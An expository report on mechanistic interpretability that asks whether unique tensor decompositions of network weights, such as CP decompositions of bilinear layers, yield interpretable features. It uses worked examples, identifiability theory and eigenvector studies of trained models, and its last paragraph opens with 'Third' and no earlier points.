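# Does a unique mathematical decomposition of a neural network yield interpretable features?

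## What do "identifiable" and "interpretable" mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by an array of learned numbers, the weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes on a list of numbers, the activations. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody designs the intermediate steps. The field that tries to work out what those steps do is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description.

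Individual neurons are poor units for interpreting a network, even though they are its most obvious parts, because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Researchers therefore look for other parts, such as terms that sum to the weights, or the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary). A large array of numbers can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. A few kinds of decomposition, however, have only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the parts, and it is natural to hope that those parts are the ones the network itself uses.

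In *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) write that some tensor decompositions have strong uniqueness guarantees, which "allow for a direct interpretation of their factors". They later write that unique recovery of a network's weights "supports" interpretability, and in one place they describe it as "ensuring" the interpretation of the hidden representations. These claims differ considerably in strength. The theorems behind them establish when weights can be recovered, but don't address what the weights mean.

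Researchers wanted unique decompositions for the sake of interpretability before they applied the idea to neural networks. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016) observes that signal-processing researchers want uniqueness because it guarantees that they can separate mixed signals, while machine-learning researchers want it so that they can interpret the dimensions a model has learned. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously calls one such decomposition "often interpretable".

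This report uses "factor" for a vector or term that a decomposition returns, whether or not anyone has shown that it means anything, and "feature" for a proposed unit of the network's internal representation or computation. The hope is that when a decomposition is unique, its factors are features.

### Why the factors of a matrix depend on the analyst

A table of ratings has one row for each of two viewers and one column for each of two films. Viewer 1 gives the films 2 and 1, and viewer 2 gives them 1 and 2. The simplest kind of table is a rank-one matrix, the outer product abᵀ of two vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. The ratings table can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in more than one way. The sum (1, 0)(2, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(1, 2)ᵀ has one term for each viewer. The sum (1, 1)(1.5, 1.5)ᵀ + (1, −1)(0.5, −0.5)ᵀ has one term for the general level of liking and one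 for the difference in taste. Both sums reproduce the table exactly and have a sensible interpretation, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which one to prefer.

In general, collect the left-hand vectors as the columns of a matrix A and the right-hand vectors as the columns of B, so that the table is ABᵀ. Sidiropoulos and colleagues write out the freedom that remains:

ABᵀ = (AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ for every invertible matrix M,

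where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The M cancels, the product stays the same, and the factors change. This is the rotation freedom of matrix factors, though M may stretch and shear as well as rotate. For a matrix of rank 100, M has 10,000 entries, and only 100 degrees of freedom among them do nothing worse than rescale the factors. At rank one, scale is all that is left to choose.

An analyst can remove this freedom by adding a constraint. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives orthogonality as an example of the strong conditions that a matrix of higher rank needs for a unique decomposition. If the vectors on each side must be at right angles, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are ruled out, and the ratings table has only one decomposition, into the general level and the difference in taste. But the analyst chose this constraint, and there is no particular reason why two viewers'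 tastes should be at right angles.

### What a third index adds

In this literature a tensor is an array with three or more indices, and the number of indices is its order. A third index for the ratings could be the occasion, weekday or weekend, which makes a stack of two tables. A rank-one term now takes three vectors a, b and c, and its entry at position (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ. The canonical polyadic decomposition, or CP decomposition, writes a tensor T as a sum of the fewest possible rank-one terms,

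T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + a_R⊗b_R⊗c_R,

where ⊗ stands for the outer product and the number of terms, R, is the tensor's rank.

Suppose that at weekends viewer 1's ratings double and viewer 2's stay as they were. The weekend table then has rows (4, 2) and (1, 2). The two viewer terms fit both tables: keep the vectors and count viewer 1's term twice at the weekend. The general level and the difference in taste do not fit. However one weights them, they produce a table with two equal numbers on its diagonal, and the weekend table has 4 and 2 there. (If the general level had doubled at weekends and the difference had stayed put, the verdict would have gone the other way.)

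The same thing happens in larger tensors. As Borsoi and colleagues point out, slice k of a CP decomposition has the form ADₖBᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Dₖ holds the weight of each term in that slice, and all slices share the same A and B. Suppose we replace A by AM and B by BN⁻ᵀ, with M and N both invertible. The weights in slice k become M⁻¹DₖN, which must be diagonal in every slice for the result to be a CP decomposition. If slices 1 and 2 have no zero weights, then M⁻¹(D₁D₂⁻¹)M is diagonal too, so the columns of M are eigenvectors of D₁D₂⁻¹. Since D₁D₂⁻¹ is itself diagonal, its only eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes if its diagonal entries all differ, and M can then only reorder and rescale the terms. In the ratings example the entries are 1/2 and 1. If both viewers' ratings had doubled, the entries would be equal, the weekend table would be double the weekday table, and M could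 again be any invertible matrix.

*Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) defines a CP decomposition as unique when every other decomposition of the same tensor with the same number of terms differs only in the order of its terms and the scaling of its vectors, with the scale factors within each term cancelling. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) stresses that, unlike matrix decompositions, CP decompositions can be unique without extra constraints such as orthogonality.

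The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known sufficient condition in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank k(A) of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k of its columns is linearly independent. If

k(A) + k(B) + k(C) ≥ 2R + 2,

where C collects the third vectors, the decomposition is unique. The ratings example just qualifies, with 6 on both sides. For a tensor of size d × d × d whose vectors are in general position, the condition covers ranks up to 1.5d − 1, as *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* works out; with d = 100 that is 149 terms. The condition is far from necessary. Newer results that Borsoi and colleagues cite extend uniqueness to roughly d²/3 terms, more than 3,000 for the same d, for all tensors of such a rank outside a set of measure zero. The result matters for networks because the weights of some layers form an order-three tensor. The cleanest case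 is the bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input element by element and then mixes the products linearly.

A tensor determines its factors uniquely only once someone has chosen the form of decomposition and the number of parts. The Tucker decomposition, which lets each vector of one index combine with every vector of the others through a core array, is not unique even where the CP decomposition of the same tensor is. The uniqueness theorems also apply only to exact decompositions. Tarasov and colleagues note that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so practitioners choose the number of parts, R, by rule of thumb, and that for a given R of two or more, a best approximation may not exist.

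### Identifiable: the same answer or the right answer

Statisticians call something identifiable if an object or a body of data determines it, under stated assumptions and up to harmless ambiguities such as order and scale. In the textbook definition, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions for the data. For example, if the data depend on two parameters only through their sum, neither parameter is identifiable, because no amount of data can separate them.

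Econometricians gave "identifiable" a second meaning. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one of the structures a model allows could have produced the distribution of the observed variables. This question assumes that a true structure exists and that the model contains it, which the statistician's definition does not require.

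Nelson and colleagues illustrate the gap with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares line has slope 1 and intercept −1/6. With enough data, anyone who fits the line correctly will get those two numbers, so they are identifiable, but the process that produced the data contains no straight line. The slope describes the straight line closest to the curve over a particular range of x, so it changes to 2 if x is spread between 0 and 2, even though the law connecting y to x stays the same.

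They define this difference for neural networks. A representation is statistically identifiable if any two optimal solutions of the training problem give the same representation, up to a stated group of simple transformations and an error of at most ε. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal solution gives the variables that actually generated the data, up to the same transformations and error. They describe the first kind of representation as consistent and the second as consistently "correct". Under mild conditions on the allowed transformations, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse is false, and the straight line is a counterexample.

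The strength of an identifiability claim depends on its "stated group of simple transformations". Nelson and colleagues discuss a theorem about language models that predict the next word. With perfect training on unlimited data, the representation just before the output is the same in every training run, up to an unknown linear map. That map, like the matrix M, preserves the space but can change every axis within it, so such a result cannot pick out individual features. Nelson and colleagues also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates, and 0.131 when they allowed any linear map, so the two copies' spaces are more alike than their axes.

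Uniqueness of a CP decomposition is narrower still, because it fixes only the factors of one array. If that array holds a trained network's weights, retraining from another random start may produce a different array with its own unique factors.

### Interpretable: three properties under one name

People call a feature interpretable when it has one or more of at least three properties, and it can have any one without the others. It may be legible, meaning that a person can say what it responds to and predict its activity on new inputs. It may match a generating factor, which is a variable in the world or in a simulator that helped produce the data, such as an object's position. Or the network may use it, meaning that deliberately changing the feature inside the network (an intervention) changes the output.

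A toy case pulls the three apart. A simulator draws a white dot on a black square, choosing the horizontal position x and the vertical position y independently. A network sees the picture and has to output x + y. Let its last hidden layer have three units:

- p equals x, and the output ignores it;
- q equals (x + y)/2 + g, where g is some tangled function of the picture that nobody can describe;
- r equals (x + y)/2 − g, and the output is q + r.

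The network does its task perfectly. The unit p is legible and matches a generating factor, but the network does not use it. The network does use q, since removing q spoils the output, but q is illegible and matches nothing in the simulator. The sum q + r is both legible and used, but it corresponds to a mixture of the simulator's two variables rather than to either one.

Similar cases occur in real networks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, so the network was using those features before they were legible to anyone. Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as on the feature.

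### The inference and its missing step

Written out in full, the hoped-for argument goes like this.

1. An object, such as a weight tensor or a set of activations, has exactly one decomposition of a stated kind, up to order and scale.
2. The object therefore fixes the factors, whatever basis the analyst prefers and wherever the algorithm starts.
3. What the object fixes in this way is meaningful. (This is the unsupported step.)
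4. So the factors are features, and people can interpret them.

Theorems like Kruskal's can establish that a decomposition is unique, so the object determines the factors, given the form and the number of terms. No theorem shows that factors determined this way are meaningful. Kruskal's condition concerns the linear independence of columns and doesn't involve the network's inputs, what happens to its output, or a human reader.

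How far identifiability is from interpretability also depends on the sense of "interpretable". Legibility depends on the person reading the features, and the premises include nothing about people. Structural identifiability would imply that the features match the factors that generated the data, but it requires an extra assumption about how the data were generated. The case that the network uses the features seems stronger, at least for factors of the weights, because the network computes with its weights. But the inputs that occur in practice may never activate a given factor, or later layers may cancel its effect.

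The argument that a unique decomposition must be meaningful is appealing because rotation freedom is a real problem. Someone who reports a "difference in taste" in the two-by-two ratings table as a discovery is partly reporting their own choice of M. The same problem can lead people to the converse claim, that what is not unique cannot be meaningful, but either claim could be true without the other. If the converse were true, a researcher should discard the general level of liking in that table because an equally exact alternative exists, even if the general level predicted how both viewers rated the next ten films.

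## What does a unique decomposition of a bilinear layer recover?

A bilinear layer is a good place to check whether unique factors are features. Hidden neuron j adds the product of its two linear functions, wⱼ·x and vⱼ·x, to the output along a vector pⱼ. With R hidden neurons the output is

y = p₁(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + … + p_R(w_R·x)(v_R·x).

Multiplying out the brackets turns each output coordinate into a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, yₐ = Σ Bₐᵢₖ xᵢ xₖ. The weights Bₐᵢₖ are the entries of the tensor

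B = p₁⊗w₁⊗v₁ + … + p_R⊗w_R⊗v_R,

and each entry gives the strength with which the pair xᵢ and xₖ drives output a.

Most language models in use have a gated version of this layer, such as SwiGLU, which applies a nonlinearity called Swish to one of the two linear functions before multiplying them. Because of this nonlinearity, no tensor of this kind represents the layer. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) notes that the layer without the nonlinearity "is precisely a CPD" (a CP decomposition).

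### The factors are the neurons

If no shorter sum produces B, the trained weights are a CP decomposition of B. If that decomposition is also unique, any algorithm that finds a CP decomposition of B will return the vectors pⱼ, wⱼ and vⱼ, up to order and scale. These vectors are the weights of the hidden neurons and can be read directly from the trained model.

Layers of realistic shape easily meet the conditions for uniqueness. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained a small image classifier with 300 inputs to its bilinear layer, 300 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. If its weights are in general position, the left side of Kruskal's condition is 10 + 300 + 300 = 610 and the right side is 602, so the decomposition is unique. A follow-up by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a small language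 model whose layers are 512 wide with 2,048 hidden neurons. These layers do not meet Kruskal's condition (1,536 is less than 4,098), but the newer bound allows roughly d²/3 terms, or about 87,000. Untrained layers with random weights meet these conditions just as easily.

The weights of a bilinear layer may not form a CP decomposition when some neurons are superfluous. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), which treats a related kind of network, calls a neuron inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if another neuron in the layer has the same incoming weights. In a bilinear layer, two neurons with the same w and v can be merged by adding their output vectors. A CP decomposition would then have fewer terms than the layer has neurons.

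A unique CP decomposition does not separate the jobs of a polysemantic neuron, one that does several unrelated jobs, although such neurons are what led researchers to look beyond neurons. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are non-zero only in text about cooking, and x₃ and x₄ only in computer code. One neuron computes (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄). Its value is x₁x₂ on a recipe and x₃x₄ on a program, because the cross products x₁x₄ and x₂x₃ are always zero. The CP decomposition returns this neuron as a single component, with w = (1, 0, 1, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1). A layer with a separate neuron for each job would give the same outputs on every recipe and every program, but it has a different tensor. The CP factors depend on the layer's output for every possible x, including text that is both a recipe and a program. They therefore don't reflect which of the xᵢ are non-zero together in real text, which is the information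 needed to separate the two jobs.

### What the layer's function leaves open

The tensor B also records the order of each neuron's two vectors, which has no effect on the output because (w·x)(v·x) = (v·x)(w·x). *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out that in a gated layer, swapping the two vectors generally does change the output, because only one of the two linear functions passes through the nonlinearity.

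The swap is one of many changes to the weights that leave the output the same. The product of two different inputs xᵢ and xₖ appears twice in the sum for each output, once with weight Bₐᵢₖ and once with weight Bₐₖᵢ, so only the total of the two weights matters. Replacing both weights with their average makes every slice of the tensor a symmetric matrix and doesn't change the output for any input. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when the symmetric parts of their tensors are equal. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) base a method for comparing networks on this fact in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*.

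With two inputs x and y and the single output xy, for instance, all of these slices compute the same function:

[[0, 1], [0, 0]], [[0, ½], [½, 0]] and [[0, 3], [−2, 0]].

The matrix on the left has rank one and the other two have rank two, so even the number of terms in the shortest decomposition depends on how the layer stores its function.

Someone who wants to explain the function would naturally decompose the symmetric part, since the function does fix that. But the CP decomposition then usually stops being unique. A neuron with different w and v turns into two terms, ½p⊗w⊗v and ½p⊗v⊗w, which share the output vector p. Their sum is p times a rank-two matrix, and the rotation freedom of matrix factors comes straight back. For the product xy it looks like this:

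xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²] = ¼[(2x + y/2)² − (2x − y/2)²].

Both expressions are differences of two squares, and replacing the 2 and the ½ with any number t and its reciprocal gives infinitely many more. The same problem arises when the squared terms are quadratic instead of linear. *Polynomial-Time Power-Sum Decomposition of Polynomials* (2022) proves that the sum of the squares of two random quadratics always equals the sum of the squares of two different ones, again because matrix factors are not unique.

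If the allowed part is a product of two linear functions instead of a square, xy has only one decomposition, into x and y, up to order and scale. If the allowed parts are squares of linear functions whose vectors are perpendicular, xy again has only one decomposition, into the squares of x + y and x − y, because the candidate vectors (t, 1/t) and (t, −1/t) are perpendicular only when t is 1 or −1. A reader who thinks of x and y as two conditions would see an AND gate in the product, but a comparison between a sum and a difference in the squares. The layer computes xy in both cases, and the analyst's choice of allowed part determines which description is unique.

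Products lose their uniqueness too once several neurons feed a single output. For example,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + x₃) + x₃(x₄ − x₁).

More outputs can restore uniqueness. If x₁x₂ goes to one output and x₃x₄ to another, any other pair of products that gives the same two outputs must consist of mixtures of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. A mixture in which both have non-zero weight has a matrix of rank four, but the matrix of a product has rank at most two, so only the original products remain. The weekend ratings ruled out the rival account of the two viewers' tastes in the same way. Each part here is an output vector times a matrix of rank two, which makes it somewhat larger than a CP term. Borsoi and colleagues call such a sum of low-rank pieces a block-term decomposition and list it among the generalisations of the CP decomposition. So in favourable cases the function alone determines the neurons, up to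 order, scale and swaps, provided that the analyst requires each part to be a product.

### One layer, several unique answers

A layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs is small enough to work in full:

y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)²
y₂ = x₁² − (x₁ + x₂)²

Each neuron squares a single linear function, so w and v coincide and the tensor is already symmetric in its inputs. The neurons' input vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their output vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The tensor has one slice for each output:

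B₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and B₂ = [[0, −1], [−1, −1]].

All three factor matrices have two independent columns, so Kruskal's condition holds with equality (2 + 2 + 2 = 2·2 + 2), and the neurons are the only CP factors. Someone with only the two slices could find the neurons using the eigenvector argument that explained uniqueness for the ratings table. The product B₂B₁⁻¹ is [[1, −2], [0, −1]], and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are the ratios of each neuron's weight on y₂ to its weight on y₁.

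Now suppose the analyst takes one output at a time and asks for squares along perpendicular directions. A symmetric matrix has exactly one such decomposition when its eigenvalues all differ, and its eigenvectors supply it. For y₁ the result is

y₁ ≈ 2.62(0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂)² + 0.38(−0.53x₁ + 0.85x₂)².

Neither direction is a neuron, and the eigenvectors for y₂ are different again. We can also compute the output direction from the tensor by flattening the two input indices into one and taking a singular value decomposition, the standard method for finding the strongest directions of a matrix. This is a simple version of a higher-order singular value decomposition. The table gives the directions from each rule, scaled to length one.

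| Rule | Output examined | Input directions |
|---|---|---|
| CP decomposition | y₁ and y₂ together | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Perpendicular squares | y₁ | (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85) |
| Perpendicular squares | y₂ | (0.85, −0.53) and (0.53, 0.85) |
| Perpendicular squares | y₁ + y₂ | (1, 0) |
| Perpendicular squares | y₁ − y₂ | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Flattening, strongest output direction | 0.88y₁ − 0.47y₂ | (0.76, 0.65) and (−0.65, 0.76) |

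The decomposition in each row is unique under its own rule, but the decompositions differ in which parts are active on a given input. When x = (1, −1), the neuron for x₁ + x₂ is inactive and the other neuron contributes all of y₁, which equals 1. In the eigenvector decomposition, both parts are active and contribute about 0.28 and 0.72 to y₁.

Which row to prefer depends on the purpose. The CP decomposition describes the layer more compactly, because it covers both outputs with two directions, while the eigenvectors of y₁ and y₂ need four. Someone who wants to know which input of a given size raises y₁ the most would prefer the eigenvector (0.85, 0.53), which raises it more than either neuron's direction does. Eigenvectors can also find the neurons if the analyst happens to pick output directions that isolate them, as the rows for y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂ show.

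### Identifiability in deep polynomial networks

Most networks have many layers, and the function of the whole network need not determine a hidden layer's output. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study when it does. Every hidden neuron in their networks raises one linear function of its input to a power r. The worked example has this form, with r = 2, but a general bilinear layer does not, because its neurons multiply two different linear functions.

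For a network with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons and d₂ outputs, they use a Kruskal-type theorem to show that the function determines almost every choice of weights, up to the order and scale of the neurons, if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1).

In the worked example, the right side of the condition is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, so squares are enough. With one output instead of two, it is 3, so squares (r = 2) don't meet the condition. The decomposition is not unique in that case, as the two ways of writing xy as a difference of squares show. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With squares, however, identifiability is impossible if a layer with d inputs has more neurons than the d(d + 1)/2 distinct products of two of those inputs.

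Their main theorem is that a deep network is identifiable if every pair of consecutive weight matrices, treated as a separate network, is identifiable when its number of inputs is reduced to the narrowest width so far. It follows that networks whose layers never get wider are identifiable with squared activations in every layer, as long as they have at least two outputs. It also follows that networks with any widths of two or more are identifiable if the activation powers are high enough, at least 2d − 1 for a layer of d neurons.

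"Identifiable" has a weaker meaning in the deep case, however. Usevich and colleagues prove that for almost all weights only finitely many essentially different settings give the same function, and they conjecture that there is only one. The conjecture leaves room for exceptions, and they supply a neat one. The pair of outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² comes from a network that squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the squares, and squares those. It also comes from a network that begins by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of those squares is x₁² + x₂², half their difference is 2x₁x₂, and

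(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)²

gives the second output. Every pair of consecutive weight matrices in these networks is unique, and yet one network has x₁ and x₂ as its first hidden units while the other has their sum and difference.

Two later papers get closer to uniqueness by allowing other activations. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for polynomial activations of high enough degree, a network's function determines its weights up to reordering, provided no neurons are inactive or redundant. The proof is complete for networks with one hidden layer but rests on a conjecture for most deeper ones. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* proves the result for deep networks without biases, for almost every polynomial activation above a certain degree. That degree is higher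 than two, so the theorem does not cover stacks of squaring or bilinear layers.

Usevich and colleagues describe identifiability as "a key property for ensuring interpretability". Their theorems give good reason to think that, in many polynomial networks, the function determines the hidden neurons. This is an improvement over the matrix case, where any invertible M produces equally good factors. But the units it determines are still neurons, and a neuron that responds to both recipes and programs is just as hard to describe after we prove that no other neuron could replace it.

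### Eigenvectors of trained layers

The most developed attempt to interpret bilinear layers from their weights does not use the CP decomposition. Pearce and colleagues choose an output direction u that already has a meaning, such as the vector that the network uses to score the digit 5. Combining the slices of the tensor with the weights in u gives a symmetric matrix Q, and its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ split the score into separate squares:

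u·y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This is the perpendicular-squares rule from the table. The split is exact, no term mixes two eigenvectors, and keeping the terms with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to Q at any given rank. The split also requires no data beyond what went into training.

The first test of the decomposition used networks with one bilinear layer that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were appreciably different from zero. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On a similar collection of clothing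 images, the leading eigenvectors acted as edge detectors for features such as the gap between trouser legs. Across training runs, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Uniqueness cannot explain why these eigenvectors look legible, because other eigenvectors that were just as unique did not. When Pearce and colleagues trained networks without input noise, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise made them look like strokes and digits. In their earlier paper, training with both noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave much cleaner pictures than training without regularisation, at the same accuracy. The eigendecomposition worked the same way on all of these networks, so the difference came from the training.

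Truncation gives some evidence that the network uses the leading eigenvectors. The earlier paper reports that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the follow-up reports a loss of 0.01% from keeping only a handful. This shows that a small part of each matrix Q is enough for nearly all of the network's accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the individual eigenvectors, because the truncated matrix can also be written as a sum of the same number of squares along other, non-perpendicular directions, which would give exactly the same accuracy.

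A test with a known answer comes closer to checking the individual directions. In a public challenge, a network had to label an MNIST image "true" if it resembled a certain picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and "false" otherwise, and contestants had to work out the rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two output scores. One large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector matched the hidden picture. This is a clear success, but the task suits the method unusually well, because each eigenvector contributes a squared term that is large when the image strongly matches a pattern or its opposite, which is nearly the rule the network had to learn.

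They also built adversarial masks, patterns that make the network misread a digit when added to the image. The eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image would excite several. To avoid this, they used the ten leading positive eigenvectors to compute a pattern that excites one of them and none of the other nine. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the network's answers towards 3, even though they did not look like a 3. For a network trained without noise, a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. The masks show that the eigenvectors affect the output, including the illegible ones at the edge. But the masks change the input and not a feature inside the network, and each mask depends on the other nine eigenvectors as well as its target.

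Language models have no short list of classes to supply the output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of bilinear layers. One example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output feature they call "not-good" activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". The strongest entries in the feature's matrix pair negation features with features for negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the circuit resembles an AND gate. The terms for the matrix's two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, predict the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active.

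This circuit is the xy example in a trained network. With a and b for the two eigenvectors,

0.62(a·x)² − 0.66(b·x)² ≈ (0.79a·x + 0.81b·x)(0.79a·x − 0.81b·x).

A single product of two nearly perpendicular directions produces two eigenvalues of opposite sign and nearly equal size. Neither negation nor sentiment has much effect alone, so each must lie near a direction in which one of the product's factors is zero. One factor therefore responds mainly to negation and the other mainly to sentiment. The product describes the circuit in the terms a person would use, whereas each eigenvector mixes negation and sentiment and makes sense only together with the other.

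The broader results on language are encouraging, but they depend on how long the autoencoder was trained. In three bilinear transformers, the largest with 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector predicted the activity of an average autoencoder feature with a correlation of about 0.65, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features passed 0.75. But when Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer for different lengths of time, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 as training grew sixteenfold, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The eigenvectors are unique once the output direction is fixed, but here that direction came from a separately trained autoencoder and depended heavily on when its training stopped.

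The choice of output direction matters even without an autoencoder. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues analysed how a one-layer language model predicts the word "swim" and at first got eigenvectors for grammatical patterns that suit any verb. After subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, they got eigenvectors for water, pools and aquatic animals. The flattening method does not require choosing an output direction. On MNIST, its strongest output direction separated digits with a marked vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a horizontal one, chiefly 5. This description of the layer is also legible but differs from the one given by single digits, and Pearce and colleagues did not find the flattening results particularly more interpretable than the single-digit ones.

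They acknowledge that eigenvectors have limits as features. Squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its opposite, so an eigenvector can have different meanings on its positive and negative sides. One eigenvector for the digit 1 had 1s of different slants on its two sides. The leading positive eigenvector for "swim" covered phrases that can precede any verb, such as "love to", as well as talk of putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". They expect eigenvectors to mix meanings more often in language models, where most possible inputs are absent at any one time.

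Because eigenvectors must be perpendicular, the method also has to split or blend real features that are not at right angles, as it did with (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the worked example. Among the digits, the three images that most strongly activated the leading eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect a negative eigenvector, which responds to a horizontal bar in the middle of the image, to cancel that response, in which case the leading eigenvector could not be interpreted alone. They suggest replacing the eigenvectors with a sparse dictionary learned from the tensor. This would remove the perpendicularity requirement that made the squares unique, so sparsity would have to ensure uniqueness instead.

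All of this requires a bilinear layer, which Tarasov and colleagues see as the main practical obstacle because a developer would have to train such a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues instead converted an existing model. They gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the 3 trillion in its original training. The conversion raised its loss by about 0.05 compared with the same extra training without the change. Among their small models trained from scratch, those with SwiGLU layers reached the bilinear models' final loss with 6% less data, but the difference almost vanished when both had the same training time.

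## Can a unique decomposition be meaningless?

Random numbers give a simple example of a unique decomposition without meaning. Roll a die twelve times and arrange the results into two rank-one terms, say a₁ = (4, 1), b₁ = (2, 5), c₁ = (1, 3) and a₂ = (3, 6), b₂ = (1, 1), c₂ = (2, 2). Their sum is a stack of two tables:

[[14, 26], [14, 17]] and [[30, 66], [18, 27]].

This stack has only one CP decomposition, for the same reason that the weekday and weekend ratings had only one. One term's weight triples from the first table to the second while the other's stays the same, and no other pair of terms fits both tables. An algorithm given the two tables will return the dice rolls, up to order and scale. Unlike the two viewers' tastes, the dice rolls don't describe anything.

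### Uniqueness in an untrained layer

Random numbers usually give a unique decomposition, as the dice did. With two tables and two terms, uniqueness fails only if the weights of both terms change by the same ratio or if two of the vectors are proportional. Continuous random numbers meet either condition with probability zero. Mathematicians call a decomposition generically unique if it is unique for all factors outside a set of measure zero. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* points out that the probability of drawing random factors with a non-unique decomposition is then zero.

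Counting free numbers shows how many terms this can cover. A d × d × d tensor has d³ entries. A rank-one term has 3d − 2 free numbers, because it has three vectors of length d and two of the three scales are arbitrary. Once the terms together have more free numbers than the tensor has entries, a generic decomposition cannot be unique. The bound of roughly d²/3 terms comes very close to this limit. Its exact form, which Borsoi and colleagues also give, is

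R < ⌈d³/(3d − 2)⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For d = 512 it allows every rank below 87,495. An older theorem in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) allows up to d²/4 terms when d is a power of two, which is 65,536 here.

Pearce and colleagues' language model used layers with 2,048 hidden neurons. An untrained layer of the same shape has about 2% as many terms as the bound allows, so its CP decomposition is unique with probability one if its initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. Finding that a trained layer's factors are unique therefore reveals almost nothing about whether they are meaningful, because uniqueness was practically certain before training began.

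This argument requires the factors to be random, which is different from filling the whole tensor with random entries. A 512 × 512 × 512 tensor with 134 million independent random entries needs at least 87,496 terms, and at such ranks uniqueness is rare or impossible. The random layer has a unique decomposition because it has only 2,048 neurons. Mathematicians prove many of these theorems for complex numbers, whereas network weights are real, but *Coupled tensor models* notes that complex identifiability implies real identifiability for tensors of the same size.

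Third, the tensor must keep the order of each neuron's two input vectors, because the tensor's symmetric part usually has no unique CP decomposition. *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (2015) proves a separate uniqueness theorem for fully symmetric tensors, with a list of exceptions. But each term in that decomposition is a power of a single vector, so the theorem doesn't cover a layer whose outputs have their own index.

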